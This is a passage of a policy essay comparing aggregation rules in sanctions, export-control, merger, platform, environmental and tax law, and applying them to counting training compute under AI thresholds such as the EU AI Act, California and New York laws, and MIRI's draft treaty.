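The US Treasury and Commerce departments deal with new companies by looking at who owns them. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and organisations whose property Americans must freeze. Since 2008, it has also presumed that a company is frozen, or "blocked", if a blocked person owns at least half of it. But as White & Case explain, until August 2014 OFAC informally advised that it did not add up the shares of several blocked owners. Two blocked partners with 49% each could therefore own 98% of a company that was still free to trade. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) changed this by adding their shares together. OFAC does not have to show that the owners worked together or wanted to avoid sanctions.

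When companies own other companies, the share OFAC counts can differ from the blocked persons' economic share. Once blocked persons together own at least half of a company, all of that company's shareholdings count. If it owns half of a second company, the second is blocked too, although the blocked persons' economic share in it may be only a quarter. OFAC can also count less than the economic share because, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons*, a company that is less than half owned by blocked persons drops out of later calculations. Suppose a blocked person owns 30% of a shipping line directly and 49% of a holding company that owns another 60% of the line. The person's economic share in the line is 59.4%, but OFAC counts only 30%.

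Blocked persons can also sell just enough shares to get below 50%. Morgan Lewis (2014) advised companies to check that any such sale was not a sham. Torres Trade Law describes blocked persons who have apparently reduced their stake but still make the company's decisions or act through proxies. OFAC published guidance on such sham transactions in 2026, and Davis Polk's *OFAC guidance on “sham transactions” erodes the Fifty Percent Rule for ownership* (2026) argues that the guidance blurs a previously clear line between ownership and control. OFAC's warnings suggest that some owners now disguise their stakes instead of dividing them, though the warnings don't show how common this is.

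The Commerce Department adopted the 50% test much later. Its Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations that generally cannot receive certain American goods without a license. For years, these restrictions did not apply to a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company unless the department's Bureau of Industry and Security listed the subsidiary too. The Bureau's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that listed companies could keep creating new foreign companies, each of which the Bureau then had to find and add to the list.

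Under the 2025 Affiliates Rule, the restrictions apply automatically to any foreign company in which listed companies together own 50% or more. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the company, even if the owner subject to them holds only 15%. An exporter is liable for mistakes even if it was not at fault, and it has a duty to find out who owns its customer. If it knows that a listed company owns part of the customer but cannot find out how much, it must settle the question before exporting, apply for a license or find an exception that applies. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* notes that the rule does not automatically cover a company that listed parties control without owning half of it, and does not cover American companies at all.

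The rule applied for six weeks. After a trade agreement between the United States and China, the Bureau suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then continued the suspension until 10 January 2027. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026), the two governments had extended their trade agreement to the same date. The Bureau has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes, so it will apply again in January unless the Bureau acts again.

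Six weeks is too short to show whether the rule discourages new shell companies, especially since a temporary license allowed some of the affected exports during that time. The rule's history shows that governments can bargain away an aggregation rule without finding fault in its drafting. The members of a joint lab would also have other business with one another, so they should decide in advance who may suspend such a rule.

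### Company sales, online platforms and peat bogs

European Union law requires companies to notify the European Commission of large mergers and wait for its approval before completing them. Under the main test, a merger counts as large only if at least two of the companies each have a turnover above €250 million in the EU. When a company sells part of its business, only that part's turnover counts on the seller's side. Leaving aside an alternative test with lower figures, a seller could therefore divide a business with a turnover of €300 million into two halves, each below the threshold, and sell them to the same buyer a few months apart.

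Article 5(2) of the EU Merger Regulation (2004) prevents this by treating such sales between the same parties within two years as a single merger that takes place on the date of the last sale. The second sale therefore brings the first back for review, even if the buyer legally completed it a year earlier. The rule applies regardless of the parties' motives and, according to the Commission's Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice (2008), regardless of whether the two businesses are in the same industry.

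A fixed period is easy to apply, but companies can wait it out. The two-year rule depends on companies being unwilling to wait, since a buyer who wants a whole factory rarely wants half of it for two years. The Commission's case records are little help in judging whether this works, because they include divided sales that companies notified but not sales that companies kept whole or postponed until the two years were over.

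The Digital Markets Act (2022), an EU law on very large online platforms, uses a test based on a company's purpose in dividing a service instead of a time period. The Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", and presumes that a very large company is one if it runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Article 13 forbids companies to divide a service in order to stay below the Act's thresholds, whether by contractual, technical or any other means. If a company does so, the Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper. The Commission can also demand information as soon as it suspects a company of dividing a service for this purpose.

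A company may also argue that it never had a single service to split. In 2023, Apple argued that its Safari browser was really three browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version reached the thresholds. The Commission decided that Safari was a single service because people use it for the same purpose on every device, so it didn't have to accuse Apple of splitting anything. The Commission's first fines under the Act, on Apple and Meta in April 2025, were for other breaches and so didn't test the ban on splitting.

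Environmental law must deal with harm that many small projects cause together, sometimes under different owners. A 1985 EU directive required an environmental assessment of projects likely to have significant effects, but let member states set thresholds for some types. Ireland required an assessment of peat extraction only on areas of at least 50 hectares. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96, 1999), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by basing thresholds only on a project's size. A small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place, and a group of small projects can have significant effects even if none of them reaches the threshold. Ireland had also failed to make sure that developers could not avoid an assessment by splitting their projects.

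The Court put the duty on Ireland, which had written the threshold, and left it to work out how to add projects up. Because the Court was concerned with cumulative effect, projects may have to count together even if their owners never spoke to one another. This link is much broader than common ownership or a shared plan, but it makes it harder for a developer to know in advance whether a small project needs an assessment. The Court held that the Commission could prove its case from the wording of Irish law without showing what had happened in practice. The ruling is therefore poor evidence of how common splitting was in Ireland, and it doesn't show whether a better threshold would reduce it.

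Most of the rules that ignore intent rely on a fixed number instead, such as one day, two years or 50%. The structuring offense and Article 13 do not need a fixed period because they depend on purpose.

| Rule | What it adds up | Period | What links the parts | Does intent matter? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day cash rule | Cash in or cash out at one bank | One business day | Same person, if the bank knows | No | The bank files a report |
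| Structuring offense | Parts of a cash transaction, at one or more banks | No fixed period | A plan to evade the report | Yes, a purpose of evading | Up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases |
| Low-value export exception | Value of controlled goods | Per order, and per calendar year for the cap | Same order, or same customer and category for the cap | For structuring, yes; for the cap, no | The exporter needs a license |
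| Treasury and Commerce 50% rules | Shares of all listed owners | None; current ownership counts | Ownership, direct or through other companies | No | The owners' restrictions apply to the company |
| Merger Regulation, Article 5(2) | Turnover of the businesses sold | Two years | Same buyer and seller | No | The Commission reviews all the sales as one merger |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 13 | Parts of one service | No fixed period | One underlying service | Yes, for the ban | The Commission can designate the company anyway |
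| *Commission v Ireland* | Environmental effects of projects | No fixed period | Cumulative effect | No | The state must correct its thresholds |

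## Adding up training runs

Training computation is harder to add up than cash deposits, which a bank can record as fixed amounts under a customer's name. A training run's results are stored in a model's parameters, and a developer can carry them into another model by copying the parameters, merging them with others, or training the new model on the old one's outputs. Drafters of an aggregation rule for a halt therefore have to decide which runs to count together.

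### Six possible units

| Unit | What a limit on it catches | What it misses | What it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | One oversized run | Several smaller runs on the same model | A large run for a harmless purpose |
| Model | Successive runs on one model | A successor that the developer calls a new model | Years of small maintenance updates |
| Model lineage | Renamed successors, and training by outsiders on the same parameters | Separate models trained from scratch | People who make small changes to a large model they downloaded |
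| Project | Separate models built for one purpose | Projects that are separate only on paper | Loosely related research |
| Developer with affiliates | All training within a corporate group | Work by independent partners | Unrelated models |
| Period of time | Runs close together, if combined with another unit | Runs spaced out to fall in different periods | Unrelated runs that happen to coincide |

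Engineers routinely save a model's parameters during training so that they can resume from the saved copy after a hardware failure. If a rule limits each run and counts every restart as a new run, a developer can divide any amount of training into legal pieces without changing the computation. A limit per model prevents this, but a developer can get around it by giving an update a new name. A limit per lineage covers all the training that produced a set of parameters, whatever people call the model and whoever trains it.

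Adding up compute along a model's lineage does not catch models that are each trained from scratch. Suppose a lab trains five models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, one for programming, one for biology and so on, and sends each question to the right specialist. No model exceeds 10^25 FLOP and none descends from another, but the lab has put 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP into one product. A limit per project would add the five together if somebody could establish that they were one project. A limit on the developer's total would not require that judgement, but it would also count unrelated models, such as one for weather forecasting. The European Commission does not regard such a model as general-purpose, even at 10^24 FLOP, if forecasting is all it can do well.

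### The European Union's lifecycle and one-third rules

In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission adds up training computation by model, but defines "model" so broadly that the unit is close to a lineage. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Any later development by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, belongs to the same model, even after the model is on the market. A provider whose first estimate is below 10^25 FLOP must therefore track the model's computation throughout the lifecycle, and notify the Commission if later training will take the total over that threshold.

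The guidelines deal fairly well with contractors. They treat an organisation as the provider if it has another organisation develop a model for it and then puts that model on the market. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, or sometimes the consortium itself. A joint lab that hired three companies to train one model, one after another, would have to count all three companies' runs.

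Providers must generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the computation used to produce any existing parameters that the provider merges to build the model or uses as its starting point, and the computation used to generate private synthetic data.

The European Commission leaves the training of a distilled model's parent out of the model's total, and it also leaves out the training of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score another model's outputs during reinforcement learning. Leaving out reward models would matter in a halt, because the lab could use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a better reward model and then improve its main model with it. The main model's official total would rise only by the computation in its own training.

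Under a different rule, an outsider who modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The European Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, adding 2 × 10^24 falls below that threshold and adding 4 × 10^24 exceeds it. The new provider's duties under the rules for all general-purpose models cover only the modification. If the original model was in the Act's higher-risk class, the modified version is presumed to be in it too.

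The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. That threshold is sensible for deciding who should write the documentation, but it would be a poor limit for a halt. For a model of Grok-3's size, a third of the training computation is about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is fifteen times the joint lab's limit.

The criterion also refers to "the modification", in the singular, and the guidelines do not explain how to treat a series. If three unrelated companies each add 30% of the original computation, one after the other, the final model has used 1.9 times the original amount, but no company has crossed the one-third threshold. A single company that made three such changes might argue that it had not crossed the threshold either, though the European Commission decides case by case and could reasonably treat them as one modification.

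### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed an amended version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York took its definition of a frontier model almost word for word from California. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

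The New York State Senate text counts computation from the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Splitting the work on one model into three runs of 4 × 10^25 operations therefore doesn't keep the developer below the threshold. The definition of a frontier developer also includes a person who has started training and intends to use enough computation to cross the threshold.

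This is a clear improvement on SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, SB 1047 apparently counted fine-tuning only if the starting model had already passed 10^26 operations. A developer could have pre-trained a model to 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned it without limit.

New York's law is less clear than the EU's about companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a startup downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it on a few chips. The modified model is above the threshold if the original run counts. But the law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has used, or intends to use" computing power above the threshold, and the startup itself has used very little. A court would probably find that the law doesn't cover the startup, though Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models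 to check whether it covers them.

In New York, the heavier duties fall on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A company therefore cannot escape those duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But New York does not add up the operations that affiliates use to train separate models, so if two affiliates each train one with 6 × 10^25 operations, neither model is a frontier model.

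The original RAISE Act went further on distillation. According to JD Supra, it covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. The New York State Senate's text of that version defined distillation as a supervised learning technique in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have contested almost every part of that definition, for example by making the new model as large as the original, or by using reinforcement learning with the original model as judge.

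The amendments removed the distillation rule. Training a large teacher model still makes a company a frontier developer. But if another company distills that model using fewer than 10^26 operations, the law doesn't cover the result.

### Eleven runs under the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of MIRI's draft agreement. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. All training of a model that existed before the agreement would count as post-training. Among permitted runs, only those above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval.

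The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. It lists pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples, so relabeling one as another does not take a process outside the definition. Slicing is a different matter. Suppose a lab takes a model that it trained before the agreement and carries out eleven successive post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each:

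11 × 9 × 10^22 = 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Each run is 10% below the post-training limit, but together they are almost ten times that limit. Articles II to V, which contain the definitions and the limits on training and chips, have no rule that adds runs together. Even if a lawyer persuaded a tribunal to add them up, the total would still be just under the general limit of 10^24, so the lawyer would also have to persuade the tribunal to apply the post-training limit.

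The lawyer would have some good arguments. The definition includes large hyperparameter searches and iterative self-play, both of which consist of many smaller rounds of training, so eleven planned rounds might also count as one process. In Article I, governments also promise not to permit activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence. Finally, the post-training limit is clearly meant to prevent large modifications to powerful models whose weights are already public. Scher and colleagues explain that this is feasible, although nobody can stop people from using those models. Eleven rounds of training totalling 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP modify a model as much as a single run of that size.

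In practice, the approval procedure would probably stop the eleven runs. Each exceeds 10^22 FLOP, so the government concerned must report it beforehand with all the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve it in writing at the training site, and either side can refuse. The inspectors would surely notice eleven applications for one model. *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, a public version of the same provision, is weaker because it treats 30 days without a reply as approval unless the agency asks for more time.

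The lab could avoid the procedure by making each run a tenth of the size. It would then need 110 runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, none of which requires approval. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 1,600 H100s could finish them in about a week. Chips in a cluster of that size would be monitored, so inspectors might well see what was happening, but the lab would not have broken any numerical limit. The agreement's technical body could respond by lowering the thresholds at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

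The omission is surprising because the same draft explicitly addresses splitting up hardware. It requires governments to bring chip clusters above a certain size into monitored facilities, and under Article V(3) they may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips to evade this requirement". They also may not divide chips in a way that keeps a set from qualifying as a cluster. Article V(2) bars owners of smaller sets from rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring.

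The drafters may have thought of the post-training limit as a total. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says people may post-train older models "up to" the limit, which sounds more like an allowance per model than per run. It also acknowledges that counting FLOP needs more precise definitions. One added sentence would fix the problem by counting all post-training on a model and its descendants since the agreement began as one run. The lab's first run of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would then be legal, but its second would be illegal because it would bring the total to 1.8 × 10^23.

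### The counting rules of Pistillo and Villalobos

Pistillo and Villalobos offer the most detailed proposals for counting computation across several models and methods. They describe the loopholes as possibilities, and neither they, MIRI nor the Commission name a developer that has split its training to stay below a legal threshold. That is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because many developers do not publish their training computation. Developers have also had little reason to do it so far, since the thresholds in the EU, California and New York only add duties, and the Commission's power to impose fines under the EU rules began only in August 2026. The case for aggregation therefore rests mainly on how people have got around rules on cash, export orders and chips.

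Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting the computation used for fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of that used for the original training, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They want to exclude ordinary fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. At the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face hosted over a million models, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama, which is more than any regulator could track.

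The 15% comes from a calculation. In the data from a 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla, test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, has a standard deviation of about 1%. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore look for a 2% improvement, which is unlikely to be chance. Under the paper's scaling law, the extra computation for that improvement is:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

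That is 14.4% more than the original, which they round up to 15%. The derivation rests on pre-training data, and a small gain in average prediction can come with a large gain at one dangerous task. In the three families of fine-tuned models that they chart, fine-tuning always took less than 10% of the training computation, so the chart doesn't show what happens at 15%. They also cite a training method that greatly improved some results with 0.1% to 1% of the original computation.

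Fine-tuning also counts only once it reaches 15% of the original training compute. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tune it with another 14%, for a total of 1.03 × 10^26, but only the first 9 × 10^25 would count. For a model of Grok-3's size, the exempt amount would be 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost seven times the joint lab's limit. Pistillo and Villalobos add that their rule would make the American threshold of 10^26 cover models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This does not seem to follow, since such a model would need another 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP to reach it.

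The second group of techniques is model reuse. Besides distillation, it includes kickstarting, in which a trained agent helps teach a new one that may eventually surpass it, and reincarnation, in which developers use earlier agents to speed up reinforcement learning. For all three, Pistillo and Villalobos propose two rules. A model would be covered whenever its teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer had never released the teacher. When the teacher was below the threshold, the student's threshold would fall by up to a factor of ten, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

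The factor of ten combines measurements of different things. Kickstarted agents matched ordinary ones in about 9.6 times fewer steps. Reincarnation saved a factor of 10 to 15 in matching the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 in beating it. TinyBERT, one example of distillation, is a language model 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but that figure compares size rather than training computation. The direct comparison of distilled and ordinary models found a 60% saving, which is a factor of only 2.5. Applying a factor of ten to every distilled model would therefore catch many that are much weaker than the threshold assumes.

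Developers can also enlarge a model they have already trained. In model expansion, they use a small model's parameters as part of a larger one, which then learns faster than it would from scratch. The studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collect found savings of between 20% and 76% in training compute. The range is wide because the studies used different methods on different models, all of them small. The 76% comes from an image-recognition model, and the same method saved only 39% on a language model. Pistillo and Villalobos propose halving the threshold for expanded models, or cutting it to a fifth if the regulator wants to be cautious.

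The last technique is to use more computation when the model answers. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the excess into an equivalent amount of training computation and add it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP for inference. Increasing inference by a factor of 1,000 is worth about 100 times more training, so the model would count as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. (They give the increased inference figure as 10^15, which is a factor of 10,000.) In mathematics and programming, the trade-off extends much further, with extra inference reducing the training computation needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

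This would be very difficult to enforce. The amount of inference can change with every question, and the user often chooses it, so the same model could move from below the threshold to above it within a day. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that regulators would need to monitor hundreds of models. They also point out that heavy inference makes each answer more expensive, which limits its appeal as a way around the rules.

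Executive Order 14110, their main American example, is no longer in force, but later texts have dealt with several of the same gaps.

| Technique | Pistillo and Villalobos | EU guidelines | Amended RAISE Act | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it above 15% of the original | Counts if the provider does it | Counts if the developer does it | Separate limit for each run |
| Distillation | Cover students of large teachers; otherwise cut the threshold by up to ten times | Teacher's training does not count | No rule | No rule for the teacher's training |
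| Expansion | Cut the threshold by half or more | Computation behind the inherited parameters counts | Probably counts as a material modification | Separate limit for each run |
| More inference | Convert it into training computation | No conversion | No rule | No conversion |

The EU and both states are stricter on fine-tuning than Pistillo and Villalobos wanted, because their rules have no 15% exemption, but much more lenient on distillation. The savings factors are the weakest part of the proposals, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure them.

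### A formula for lineage compute

A drafter could combine the better parts of these texts in one measure:

Lineage compute = Σ C(r) + Σ w(t) · T(t)

C(r) is the computation used in run r, for each run that helped produce the model's current parameters, including runs on earlier models whose parameters it inherited. C(r) also includes the computation for any private synthetic data. T(t) is the first sum calculated for teacher model t, and w(t) is a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the teacher's computation is counted toward the student's total.

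Suppose the joint lab pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP during the halt, then adds 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^24 of fine-tuning. The lineage compute is 9 × 10^24, which leaves the lab 10^24 under the limit of 10^25. Another run of 2 × 10^24 would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25 and exceed the limit, even though no single run came close to it.

The teacher's weight is harder to set. Suppose the lab instead uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a new, smaller model on the outputs of a model of Grok-3's size, which took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. At a weight of 1%, the teacher adds 4.6 × 10^24, for a legal total of 7.6 × 10^24. At 2%, the total rises to 1.22 × 10^25, which is over the limit. At 10%, the teacher alone adds 4.6 × 10^25, so the lab could not legally train any model on the large model's outputs, even a tiny spam filter.

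A cap on the teacher's share would keep the spam filter legal. If distillation makes training at most ten times as efficient, a student trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to a model trained from scratch with at most 3 × 10^25, so the teacher's share should be at most nine times the student's own computation. With a weight of 10% and this cap, the student in the example counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP and is illegal, while a filter trained with 10^20 FLOP counts as only 10^21. If the true factor is 2.5, the cap should be 1.5 times the student's computation, and the student would count as 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP and be legal.

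The evidence does not settle which factor is right. For a short halt, the higher cap seems better, because the lab can train a wrongly postponed student model later. For a permanent law, blocking so many models would be hard to justify on such thin data.

The lab could also reduce the teacher's share by putting another model in between. Suppose it distills the large model into a middle model with 10^24 FLOP, then trains the final student on the middle model's outputs. If teachers count at a weight of 1% and only the middle model counts as a teacher, the student's total omits the large model's contribution of 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The text should therefore treat every model further up the chain as a direct teacher.

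If the total goes back to the first pre-training run, the lab also cannot fine-tune any model that was above 10^25 FLOP when the halt began, even to correct a safety fault. A second, much smaller allowance that covers only training since the vote would solve this. If it were 10^23 FLOP per lineage, as in the repaired MIRI draft, a correction that took 5 × 10^22 FLOP would be legal. The lab's planned post-training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be ninety times the allowance, even if the lab divided it into a hundred runs.

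### Double counting, unknown compute and open weights

The formula should count each training run only once, even when two merged models share an ancestor. Suppose the lab pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two copies, trains each with a further 10^24, and then averages their parameters into one model. Adding the totals for the two lineages gives 1.4 × 10^25, which is over the limit, but this counts the pre-training twice. The correct total is 8 × 10^24. For the same reason, when a model writes training data for its own next version, its earlier training is already in the first sum and should not be added again as a teacher's share.

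A lab may also lack the figures it needs to add up the computation. The European Commission lets developers estimate the training computation of some large language models as C ≈ 6 · P · D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who downloads a model can find out P, but developers often keep D secret.

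When a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the European Commission uses the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model in the higher-risk class, the one-third line is then about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original model is the size of Grok-3, this is 46 times stricter than the line based on the true figure, so the modifier has a good reason to find that figure. A halt could similarly presume that a starting model with no records is already at the limit. Members with poor records would complain, but without this presumption a lab would gain from losing its records.

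Teachers are harder to trace than ancestors because a lab has to obtain an ancestor's parameters as files from somewhere, while a teacher's outputs may be scattered across the internet. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data partly because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. A halt could sensibly count a teacher only when the lab generated or bought the outputs, or knew where they came from. A lab could then arrange for someone else to publish a large set of outputs and collect them as public data, so the exclusion should not apply to data that the lab helped publish.

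Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest test of the choice of unit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to figures in Scher and colleagues. A joint lab that started from it and counted only its own training could add almost 10^25 FLOP and finish with a model at about 1.5 × 10^25. Lineage compute prevents this by counting the inherited 5 × 10^24 toward the lab's total. It also counts the training if a friendly university takes the lab's model, trains it during the halt, and returns it afterwards.

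But counting inherited computation would be harsh on everyone else. A student who adapts a very large open model on one chip would have a model far above the limit. A national law or treaty could protect her by setting a minimum, for example by exempting anyone whose own additions to a lineage total less than 10^22 FLOP. The minimum should apply to the combined additions of each person and anyone acting on their behalf, because otherwise a lab could split its training among a hundred students.

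Drafters also have to decide whether different descendants of one model share an allowance. Within a joint lab they probably should, because the lab could otherwise make fifty copies of its best model, train each for a different subject with 10^23 FLOP, and use them together. If the same rule applied to an open model, thousands of strangers would share one allowance, and the first few to use it up would shut out the rest.

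## Substance over form in tax law and its use for AI

An aggregation rule adds up only the work classified as training, so a lab can keep computation out of the total by logging a run as an evaluation or filing linked runs under unrelated projects. Tax authorities know this problem well, because the tax on a payment depends on whether it is a wage, a dividend, a loan or a sale, and the payer usually chooses what to call it. Judges have responded with substance-over-form tests, which disregard such labels.

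### Gregory v. Helvering

The American doctrine goes back to the Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage, a company that held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United had given her the shares directly, she would have owed dividend tax, which was higher than the tax on a capital gain.

According to LexPlug's *Gregory v. Helvering*, Gregory created a new company, Averill, on 18 September 1928. On 21 September United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to Gregory. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, received the Monitor shares, and sold them at once. Averill had done no other business, and nobody had meant it to.

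Each step fitted the words of the Revenue Act of 1928. The Act's definition of a "reorganization" included a company's transfer of part of its assets to a second company that the first company's shareholders controlled immediately afterwards. Shareholders owed no tax on receiving shares under a plan of reorganization. Gregory therefore reported only a capital gain of about $76,000 when Averill dissolved, while the government wanted to tax the whole $133,000 from the sale as a dividend.

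The Court ruled for the government. It accepted that people may legally arrange their affairs to pay less tax, and it did not hold Gregory's motive against her. But it thought Congress had written the exemption for companies that reorganize a business in order to carry it on, and Averill had no business. Apart from the paperwork, a company had just given shares to its owner.

Lawyers still disagree about how far Gregory v. Helvering goes. On a narrow reading, the Court interpreted one word, "reorganization", and found that Gregory's transactions did not qualify. On a broad reading, a court may refuse any tax benefit that a taxpayer gets by following the words of the law in a way Congress did not intend. Under a rule halting AI training, the narrow reading would be enough against relabeling, since a court could find that a run was training even if the lab called it testing. It would not help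 against a lab that switched to a method that plainly isn't training.

### Britain's slower route

British judges reached the opposite conclusion at almost the same time. The Duke of Westminster signed deeds promising his gardener and other employees a weekly sum for seven years, whether or not they kept working for him. He could deduct such payments, but not wages, from his income for surtax. The gardener learned by letter that he was free to claim full wages on top, but that the Duke expected him to be content with a total equal to his old pay.

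In a decision reported in 1936, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the deduction by four votes to one. The gardener could have quit the next day and still collected his money for seven years. The deed gave him a genuine right to the payments, so the majority refused to treat them as wages merely because they served the same purpose.

A joint lab could copy this arrangement by paying a university to train a model during the halt. The contract would make the university the owner, and a letter would say that the lab expected to receive the model afterwards. A court that followed the Westminster case would respect the contract, since the university could legally keep the model.

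The House of Lords changed its approach to tax avoidance in *Ramsay* (1981). A farming company had made a taxable gain and bought a ready-made scheme to produce a matching loss. It acquired two assets designed so that one would gain whatever value the other lost. It sold the first for a profit that it said was exempt from tax and claimed the loss on the second. Each document was genuine, but the money went round in a circle and the company lost almost nothing beyond its costs. The judges held that they could consider the steps together when the planners had always meant them to work together, and that the scheme as a whole produced no real loss.

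*Barclays Mercantile v Mawson* (2004) showed that the *Ramsay* ruling did not create a general rule against tax avoidance. A Barclays company bought a gas pipeline from the Irish gas board for about £91 million, leased it back, and claimed the tax allowance for businesses that buy equipment. Most of the price went into a deposit that secured the rent, so the gas board could not freely spend it. Barclays still won, because Parliament had given the allowance to businesses that spend money on equipment for their trade, and Barclays had done so, whatever the seller did with the money. British courts now read a tax statute for its purpose and decide whether it covers the transaction "viewed realistically".

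A purposive reading therefore depends on what the legislature cared about. If a halt restricts only computation used by "the organisation", a court might conclude that the members cared about who did the training, and allow the university's run. If the members object to anyone giving the lab a more capable model, they should write that into the rule.

### Three ways to join the steps

American courts also apply the step transaction doctrine, under which they treat formally separate steps as a single transaction. They use three tests to determine when steps should be combined, and the choice of test can decide the case.

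Suppose the halt counts only computation used after the vote, and before the halt the joint lab's planners draw up one roadmap for a better programming model. In January a contractor continues pre-training the lab's existing model, using 4 × 10^24 FLOP. In March the lab uses another 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train a reward model that scores computer code. In May it uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP more for reinforcement learning on the main model with that reward model. The lab's board approves each stage separately, and no contract obliges the lab to continue. The three stages together use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, over the limit of 10^25.

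| Test | What the court has to decide | Stages joined | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Whether the lab had bound itself to the later stages when it began | None | 4 × 10^24 |
| Mutual interdependence | Whether one stage would have been pointless without another | Reward model and reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^24 |
| End result | Whether the lab intended all the stages from the start as parts of one plan | All three | 1.2 × 10^25 |

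The extra pre-training gives the lab a better model even if the lab stops there, so the interdependence test excludes that stage. The reward model is of little use until somebody trains with it, so the test includes it. Only the end-result test puts the program above the limit.

The binding commitment test is predictable, but a lab can defeat it by leaving a contract unsigned. The US Supreme Court relied on it in *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), where a company had distributed shares in 1961 and 1963 without having committed itself to the second distribution. British judges have been less willing to accept uncertainty that was built into a scheme. On the day of the Mawson decision, the House of Lords ruled against an insurer, Scottish Provident, whose advisers had deliberately left a small chance that its scheme would not go through. A court that followed this approach would disregard a lab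 board's approval of each stage if the approvals were a formality.

The end-result test has a different weakness, because it depends on what people intended at the outset. In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), several owners exchanged their restaurants for McDonald's shares and sold nearly all the shares within months. The US Tax Court treated the exchange and the sale as separate because it found that the owners had not planned to sell when they made the exchange. A lab that first thought of the reward model in March would escape in the same way, even though it would end up with the same model.

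A halt should therefore rely first on adding up computation by lineage, which works without evidence of a plan. The step tests are useful for computation that the total omits. For example, if the drafters follow the European Commission and leave out reward models, the lineage total here is only 8 × 10^24. A sensible clause would combine stages that meet either the interdependence test or the end-result test.

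### The American statute and its penalties

Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine, the main American descendant of *Gregory*, into the tax code in 2010. Before then, according to Judge Jones in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), the appeals courts had disagreed about when to respect a transaction. Some required both a real economic effect and a business purpose, some accepted either, and others weighed a list of factors.

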